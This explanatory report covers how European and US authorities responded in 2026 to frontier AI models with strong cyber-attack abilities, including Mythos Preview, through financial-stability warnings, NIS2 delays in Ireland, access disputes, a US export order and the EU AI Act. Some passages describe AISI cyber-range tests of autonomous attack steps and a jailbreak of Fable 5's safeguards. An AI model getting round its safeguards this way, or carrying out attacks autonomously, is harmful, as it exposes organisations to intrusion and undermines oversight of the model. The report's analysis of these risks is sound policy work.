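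Many banks use the same cloud services and software, so a flaw in one of those could disrupt a large group of banks at once, even if each had looked after its own systems well. The registers of suppliers that DORA requires should help supervisors spot these dependencies. But the ESRB warns that the registers might not fully capture the suppliers' own suppliers or open-source components, and some institutions do not have to keep one.

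### What the ESRB's warning rests on

The ESRB acknowledges that data on how frontier models perform in the real world are limited. Its main quantitative evidence comes from The Last Ones, an AISI range with weak security and no defenders. The report contrasts the latest models, which could complete all 32 steps, with models from the end of 2025, which completed 34% of them on average. This compares the new models' best runs with the old models' average runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, or 69%, in AISI's April test, so average performance had roughly doubled within months. That is still a remarkable increase, but a smaller one than the report suggests.

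The warning also describes frontier models as "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". A footnote in the report qualifies similar wording, explaining that the whole chain of an attack need not be fully autonomous, and that AI agents can form part of an automated process that runs without human intervention. Somebody still has to build that process, which is easier than carrying out the attack by hand but still a barrier for a criminal with no technical skill.

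The ESRB's report illustrates how attacks might affect the financial system with three scenarios, to which it assigns no probabilities. In the one closest to ordinary crime, organised gangs attack smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Some cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt and one bank fails badly enough for the authorities to step in, but the damage stays local. In the ESRB's scenarios, therefore, AI-assisted crime can rise without causing a financial crisis.

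The European statements draw on one another, so they are not independent findings. The ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning cite each other, and the ECB's president chairs the ESRB, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) notes. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets then issued a statement agreeing with the warning. This agreement shows that European supervisors had a common policy, but it adds little to the evidence about what AI can do, because much of that evidence comes from AISI and the companies that make the models.

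The authorities differ somewhat on whether the rules are adequate. The ESRB found that "no fully effective mitigation framework" existed for attacks that hit many institutions at once, while the three authorities called DORA and the EU's AI Act a solid foundation. These views can both be right, because DORA gives supervisors power over each bank but cannot make volunteers fix open-source software faster. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027.

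In its spring report, Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, had also expected several tools with abilities like those of Mythos to appear and spread widely. Its *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) concluded that this would make them more important to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB took the same view of frontier models in general and asked who in Europe should have access to them.

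### Ireland's national risk assessments

Outside finance, the broadest official account is the Irish NCSC's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025), which predates Mythos. The first edition, in 2022, identified the functions the country depends on, the organisations that provide them and how a failure at one could spread to others. For the 2025 edition, the Irish NCSC revised the threat levels using reported incidents, threat intelligence and talks with partner agencies, then asked people in each sector to review them. This is a wider range of evidence than it had for its April statement. But the method was qualitative, so readers cannot test the threat levels as they can test a success rate from a cyber range.

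The assessment ranks cybercrime as the top cyber threat to Irish citizens, businesses and infrastructure. It rates a successful attack aimed directly at Ireland's critical infrastructure as relatively unlikely, though states and groups working for them remain a significant threat. It also warns of a divide between organisations that can keep up with AI and those that cannot. The Irish NCSC thought it "a realistic possibility" that this divide would significantly affect the vulnerability of critical systems by 2027.

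That forecast has proved fairly accurate. The ESRB later made much the same argument about rich and poor financial institutions, which face some of the same fixed costs whatever their size. But the assessment's examples of AI in attacks are fake government websites, North Koreans posing as remote IT workers, and flaws in AI products. None involves a model finding unknown flaws in ordinary software, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous a few months later.

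More surprisingly, the subject was also missing from *Cyber Threats to Ireland's EU Presidency* (2026), a threat note that the Irish NCSC published in June, two months after the Mythos announcement. The note listed five kinds of threat for the second half of the year: financially motivated attacks, espionage, politically motivated hacking, destructive attacks and influence operations. The NCSC considered ransomware the most damaging of the financially motivated attacks. The note mentioned AI only under influence operations, as a way to make convincing fake videos and phishing emails.

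The omission suggests that, in June, the Irish NCSC did not see AI as a separate danger that needed its own preparations. It doesn't prove that the NCSC thought AI-assisted hacking unimportant, because the note is two pages long and concerns the presidency. The NCSC may have thought that describing the threats would help officials more than describing the tools behind them. It had recently rehearsed a cyber incident that grew into a national crisis affecting critical services, and such an exercise is useful whether a person or a model starts the attack.

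### NIS2 and the gap in Irish law

NIS2 sets security standards for organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health, energy, transport and public administration. Unlike DORA, it is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. Ireland missed the deadline of 17 October 2024 for doing so.

Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* reports that the European Commission sent Ireland a formal notice on 28 November 2024 and a second warning, called a reasoned opinion, on 7 May 2025, then referred it to the EU's Court of Justice on 8 July 2026, together with Spain, France and the Netherlands. Ireland had taken over the EU presidency a week earlier. The Commission asked for a lump sum and daily penalties until each country complied, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) also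 reported.

The National Cyber Security Bill would fill the gap. It would also give the Irish NCSC a basis in statute and update the powers for supervising organisations and enforcing the rules. In April the Irish Examiner warned that such laws might not pass before the summer recess, and they did not. On 24 August, TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that the bill was still going through the legislative process, while the Netherlands had since written NIS2 into its law. The insurance company Aon estimated that Ireland could be fined about €2.8 million, plus daily penalties. That is a small sum for a State, so the fine is unlikely to be the most serious consequence of the delay.

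The greater problem is that Ireland's rules are newest and strictest where organisations were probably best prepared. Banks are already subject to DORA, but recent attacks have disrupted essential services in Ireland at hospitals and water suppliers, which NIS2 is meant to cover. The most serious was the ransomware attack on the HSE. The 2025 risk assessment describes a smaller attack in November 2023, when attackers interfered with the controllers of a private water scheme in the west of Ireland and left up to 160 households without water for as long as two days. They were targeting equipment from a particular Israeli manufacturer, wherever in the world it was.

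Ireland's 2018 regulations, made under the directive that NIS2 replaced, still cover some operators of essential services in these sectors. Adopting NIS2 earlier would not have guaranteed better security, because an organisation can have a legal duty to patch and still lack the staff to do it. Even so, Ireland's delay in adopting NIS2 is the clearest support for the claim that existing rules are inadequate. The delay began well before Mythos, and this evidence doesn't depend on any estimate of what AI can do.

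In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to clarify NIS2, so the rules may change again before Ireland has implemented them.

### A new strategy

Ireland's previous National Cyber Security Strategy covered 2019 to 2024. In *Invest*, a chapter of its digital plan, the government committed to publishing a new one in 2026. The new strategy was to include a roadmap for adding capacity at the Irish NCSC and a cybersecurity research centre. It was to be based on the Irish NCSC's risk assessment, which made recommendations on detecting attacks, defending more actively, making services more resilient, securing suppliers and investing in national capacity.

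A draft cyber defence plan had appeared by July. *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported that Ireland faces "disproportionate" cyber threats because so many data and technology companies have their European headquarters there. The same point appears in the risk assessment, along with a warning that an attack aimed at systems elsewhere could also disrupt services in Ireland. Ireland therefore has to help protect infrastructure that matters to people in other countries.

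This makes the Irish NCSC's capacity more important than the size of the population would suggest. A bank that receives a warning about a new flaw can give it to a security team, but a small water scheme may have nobody to give it to. If AI leads to many more warnings, the State can be more useful to such organisations by helping them decide which ones matter. The ESRB similarly said that authorities in general have to build expertise and adjust their tests as the models improve.

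### Whether defenders are still ahead

By the end of 2026, officials were expressing considerably more concern than the Irish NCSC had in April. In November, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, called the threat level in the EU during 2025 and 2026 "substantial" (Kitson, 2026, *European cyber security watchdog*). It blamed geopolitical instability as well as advances in AI, so the rating does not measure the effect of AI alone. In *Cyber chief*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and argued that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could find. The same argument would apply to Irish organisations that have put off replacing old systems.

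Replacing current encryption also became more urgent. In its 2025 assessment, the Irish NCSC attributed the threat to encryption to quantum computers, which might be able to break current methods in as little as ten years. Most countries expected to need until 2035 to replace those methods. Buch's letter in July likewise linked the problem to quantum computing and left it for a separate letter. On 4 December, *Update encryption tech 'without delay', cyber security agency warns* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported a call for faster action, after the US National Security Agency warned that rapid developments in AI posed "a significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information.

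The Irish NCSC's judgement in April and the ESRB's in June can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because they cover different groups and periods. The Irish NCSC was describing who had the best tool in mid-April, and was thinking mainly of the companies that make software. The ESRB was looking several years ahead and was concerned with the institutions that have to install what those companies produce, many of which can be behind attackers even when the software makers are ahead.

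Later events support the ESRB's expectation that attackers would eventually get comparable models, whether through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. An open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview by November, so the Irish NCSC's main reason for reassurance no longer held. There is less support for the ESRB's view that attackers would benefit more than defenders. The data on exploited flaws show no clear jump after April, though they end before that open-weight model appeared.

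Neither authority had enough evidence to settle the question. The ECB may be the first to get closer to an answer, because it can compare the banks' October plans with how quickly they patch and how often attackers get in. The State will find this comparison harder to make for most other Irish organisations until it has put NIS2 into law and provided the staff to enforce it.

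## The debate over release, access and rules

DORA and NIS2 bind the organisations that criminals attack, but the debate the explainer predicted was largely about the companies that build the models. Much of that debate had started before 28 May.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Anthropic decided on its own to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a responsible approach" and encouraged other developers to do the same, but the centre also wanted access to widen to trusted companies and government bodies around the world. It said that before releasing any model with potentially dangerous abilities, a developer should put safeguards in place, arrange how to disclose the flaws the model finds, and engage seriously with the security community, including national cyber incident response teams.

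In an editorial on 19 April, The Irish Times objected to leaving such decisions to companies and called for "a globally co-ordinated system of checks and controls". It also gave the opposing view of American technology firms, which the White House accepts, that the companies understand the industry best and that anything other than self-regulation would hold back AI's growth.

The companies' argument has some merit. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before European regulators did, and it restricted the model without waiting for a law. But its decision did not bind anyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public within weeks, and in AISI's tests that model did about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges. Anthropic's restriction could not keep that ability from criminals, although OpenAI's safeguards may have withheld much of it.

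The Irish NCSC and the newspaper disagreed less than it may seem. The agency approved of what Anthropic had chosen to do, without necessarily endorsing the company's right to make that choice. The agency's conditions would make a reasonable first draft of a licence, but it had no power to impose them.

In the United States, the online journal Just Security argued that a government that refuses to regulate the most powerful AI companies still ends up needing them, and that Washington now depended on a company with which it was "openly at odds".

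### The comparison with banking before 2008

The April editorial based its argument on the 2008 financial crisis, which it attributed to the light regulation that banks had campaigned for in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The banks had argued that stricter rules would slow the economy.

Parts of the comparison are sound. Irish banks kept the profits from the property boom, and the State put about €64 billion into them when the loans failed. Similarly, an AI company earns revenue from its model, while a hospital or small firm bears the losses if a criminal misuses it. Cautious banks lost business to bolder ones, and an AI company that holds back a model risks the same. Supervisors before 2008 also relied heavily on banks' own measurements of risk, much as European regulators had to rely on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

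The comparison is less accurate about what went wrong. Before 2008, Irish banks were not left to regulate themselves but had a supervisor that made too little use of its legal powers. That is an argument for giving an authority the staff and the will to challenge companies, which a new law alone does not provide. Anthropic also fits the comparison poorly, because it withheld a product it could have sold, whereas the banks lent too much.

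The most important difference between regulating banks and regulating AI is what a regulator can control. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, which the State can withdraw, but anyone can download an open-weight model without one. Even very good regulation of American AI companies would not stop those downloads, so the global system that the editorial wanted would have to include China, where the leading open-weight models come from. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), proposed that the United States and China agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty". According to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, some financial regulators doubted that even a coordinated response to Mythos was possible given the state of international relations.

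The editorial offers little support for its claim that AI is far riskier than unregulated finance, reporting only that "many believe" it. Outside checks are justified even if that claim is wrong, because a company that judges its own model has an interest in the result.

### Sam Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good it is, and withholding the product makes that claim harder to check.

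Like Altman, some experts saw Anthropic's claims primarily as a marketing strategy, according to *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO added that nobody could verify the claims independently. That was too strong by 29 May, because AISI had already published its tests and software makers had confirmed some of the flaws. TNO argued more convincingly that a model able to outpace experienced experts seemed only a matter of time, even if Mythos was weaker than Anthropic claimed, because several companies were developing similar models.

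OpenAI's own conduct also weakens the charge. Before Altman's remark, the company had begun sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with "fewer capability restrictions", but only with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It later restricted access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5 too.

In April, OpenAI sold its general model with safeguards and reserved the less restricted version for defenders, whereas Anthropic withheld the whole model. In June, Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement to OpenAI's, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected users. A warning can be both good advertising and correct, and the test results are a better guide to whether it is correct than either company's motives.

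### Who gets access

A company that restricts a model has to choose who may use it. ECB president Christine Lagarde complained of an unequal playing field, although she also called Anthropic a responsible company. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported the same complaint from Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, who wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions".

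The American banks' comments illustrate Nagel's point. The Irish Times reported in April that several were already working with Mythos. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said it revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, which was also trying the model, expected "continuous improvement" in the bank's infrastructure, a benefit beyond security. Senior executives at a large European bank and a European financial infrastructure group had not been able to test it.

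The harm to European banks from being excluded is harder to judge. The banks still received the patches that Microsoft, Apple and other partners produced with Mythos, and many companies were already struggling to install patches fast enough. Exclusion mattered most for software that a bank had written itself, because no American partner would be checking it. Publicly available models could do some of the same work, though probably not as well.

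Regulators had a separate reason to want access, which was to check Anthropic's claims. A single competent tester can do that and share the results, as AISI did for the UK. No EU body had access in April.

By 11 May the European Commission was talking to OpenAI about a model that could find and exploit flaws, while still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May, the day the explainer appeared. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*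 (2026).

Anthropic's offer did not immediately give ENISA access to Mythos. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the talks had turned to guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side. The two sides also had to settle how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An agency that uses an outside company's model to look for flaws in its network may reveal those flaws to the company.

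ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but the agency did not yet have access to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### More defenders, more chances of a leak

Anthropic had a good reason not to give Mythos to everyone who asked. If each organisation with access had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ for *n* organisations. That is about 22% for 50 organisations and about 63% for 200. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 200 organisations had Mythos Preview by June.

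The 0.5% figure is invented, but criminals do try to get in. The Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's September report tried and failed. The damage would depend on what leaked, because Anthropic can cancel a stolen login once it notices the theft but cannot recall a copied list of unpatched flaws.

Each additional defender also tends to add less protection. The first partners maintained software that almost everyone uses, so their patches protected millions of other organisations, but the two-hundredth partner may protect only itself. Exceptions include a hospital or water company with unusual equipment that nobody else is checking, and a public agency like ENISA, which can pass on what it learns.

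An open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview by November, and from then on withholding Mythos Preview from trustworthy defenders did little to protect anyone. The same question of access then arises for newer and stronger models. In early June, Foo had already written for Reuters that fears of Mythos enabling attacks "now seem overstated". If that was right, the risk of a leak was a weaker reason for making ENISA wait.

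### Acting too early or too late

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in April that if governments make rules too early, they may miss the target and distort how the technology develops. If they wait too long, he said, "things can get out of control".

The EU's AI Act suffered from both problems. TNO points out that the Commission's president announced it in 2019, but it only entered into force in August 2024. Legislators started too early to foresee generative AI, which became mainstream in the meantime, so they had to adjust a text begun with other systems in mind. By the time they finished, hundreds of millions of people were using generative AI.

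Rules for a model like Mythos would probably come too late if they arrived after an open-weight model had matched it. A government can tell a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, so a law that takes five years to write will not be in time for any particular model.

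Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding early which authority has the power to act and letting it update the technical limits. The Irish NCSC's conditions would suit this approach because they refer to what a model can do, so they would still make sense for the next model. The authority could still set the limits badly, but it could correct them without waiting for a new law.

Lagarde took a different line in June. The Next Web (2026) quoted her as saying, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations." She wanted Europe to prepare. Preparation is necessary, but patching and replacing old systems take time, and delaying the release of a dangerous model is one way to get more of it.

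### The US order of June 2026

The US government, which had opposed regulation the most, was the first to act. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received an order suspending access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department issued it as an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology out of other countries.

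Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A company that cannot establish its users' nationality can easily end up blocking everyone to comply with a ban on foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish nationality.

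The account of the reasons for the order comes mainly from Anthropic, the company it was aimed at. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

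Anthropic also objected more broadly that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new models at all. It suspected that no company could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow or very expensive to find. It also monitored the model to stop successful attacks, and kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

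This is persuasive if the jailbreak was narrow. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock most of the model's cyber abilities. But the demonstration covered only one technique, and Fable 5 was closely related to a much more dangerous model, so a government might reasonably worry about what the next attempt would produce. Officials may also have had evidence they did not share. Because they published no technical case, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was prudent or a mistake.

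The order was poorly matched to the risk in one respect. Constantin reported that the public lost Fable 5, the version with the strongest safeguards, while some early users, including Dragos and Cisco, kept Mythos Preview. ENISA probably lost only the prospect of access, although the same article described it as "cut off". An ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The restrictions lasted 18 days and can explain only a small part of the agency's three-month wait.

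The US government began easing its controls on 26 June, when it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to conditions it had negotiated with Anthropic. Access to Fable 5 returned from 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Alignment with American interests is a broader test than safety, and European users have no say in it.

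Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI got clearance for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. According to Kutler and Weldon, Altman accepted working with the government on much more capable models but said the process was not quite "optimal". By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all agreed to submit models for review by CAISI, the government's testing centre.

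Anthropic, the company at the centre of the April editorial, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, including Anthropic's own, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. There was still disagreement over how much evidence the government should need and whether it should have to show it.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while the order was still in force, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which does not include Ireland. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agency heads predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change both attack and defence within months.

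The agencies asked organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, control who can log in, and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They also urged defenders to use AI. The statement named no model and proposed no rule for AI companies, so it supports preparing for attacks but does not settle who should control releases or access.

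Some coverage overstated the warning. The Irish Examiner's *Urgent action needed on cyber threats* described it as a warning that models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" were months away. The statement itself gave no data for its timeline, though agencies with access to secret intelligence may have had some. The Examiner saw no sign of an urgent response in Ireland or the rest of the EU, days before Ireland was to take over the EU presidency.

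### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act treats models such as Mythos and Fable as general-purpose AI models. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its maker used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a limit that the leading models of 2026 almost certainly exceed. The maker then has four main duties:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause
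- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model itself against theft and intrusion

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

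The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, which includes supplying a model for commercial use there without charge. It makes no exception for a small number of customers, so Anthropic's argument in April that Mythos Preview was available to only about 40 companies is not strong. Anthropic would have a better argument if it had supplied the model only outside the EU. The Act much more clearly covers Fable 5, because Anthropic sells it worldwide.

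The Act does not require a company to get approval before it releases a model. It also does not entitle a European bank to use a restricted model to check its own software. It could therefore help with the complaint that regulators knew too little about Mythos, but not with the complaint about unequal access.

### The debate in Ireland

Irish politicians discussed Mythos at the Oireachtas AI committee on 14 April, a week after its announcement. The Social Democrats TD (member of the Dáil) Sinéad Gibney called the model's existence, and its use by hackers, a risk to the State. RTÉ's *New AI model not a risk to State* reported that Richard Browne, the director of the Irish NCSC, disagreed. He said the issue was that Anthropic had "demonstrated that this is possible".

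Open-weight models have since supported Browne's point, because controlling Anthropic alone would not have stopped the ability from spreading. Gibney's concern was still sound, since hackers who obtained the model would have been dangerous whoever built it. The two views lead to different priorities, as the State should press for control over the model's release if the main problem is one company's product, but put more effort into patching and replacing weak systems if the problem is that such products are now possible.

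The government meanwhile had to put the AI Act into practice. Opening a Dáil debate on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, minister of state Niamh Smyth said the bill would "give full effect in Ireland" to the Act by creating the national bodies needed to enforce it, The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* reported. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) had warned a committee on 13 May that the oversight in the draft scheme might not be independent enough, according to its *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026).

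The Bill matters more for AI systems that Irish organisations use than for Mythos. The Commission, not the member states, supervises general-purpose models, so an Irish authority would still have no power of its own to stop Anthropic from releasing one.

Ireland held the EU presidency in the second half of 2026, which gave it more opportunity than usual to influence the European debate because it chaired most meetings of national ministers. It hosted an international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October. The Irish Times (2026) responded with an editorial headlined "who controls the machines?", and called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential".

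The same month, the AI committee heard evidence on cyber resilience and public trust, according to ADAPT's *David Hickton addresses Oireachtas AI Committee on cyber resilience* (2026). The committee was also finalising its third interim report on AI, and its members disagreed on how far to go. Some had "sought to water down" a report, according to the headline of Brennan's *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (2026).

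Ireland's position was also open to the objection that the country relied on technology companies. The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026) reported in November that witnesses had told the Oireachtas that people abroad saw Ireland as soft on AI for this reason. The witnesses came from the music industry and had their own interests in AI policy, so their testimony is weak evidence about cybersecurity. But the conflict they described is real, since strict rules could affect the companies that Ireland relies on for tax and jobs.

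On 6 December, The Irish Times published an editorial on online security headlined "AI threat requires a response". The same day, it also ran a much more sceptical column, *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, in which O'Connell (2026) complained that people issuing warnings never seemed able to name particular projects or companies that governments could shut down. That is a fair complaint about vague warnings, but the US government had done almost exactly that in June, when it named two models in an order and Anthropic switched them off the same day.
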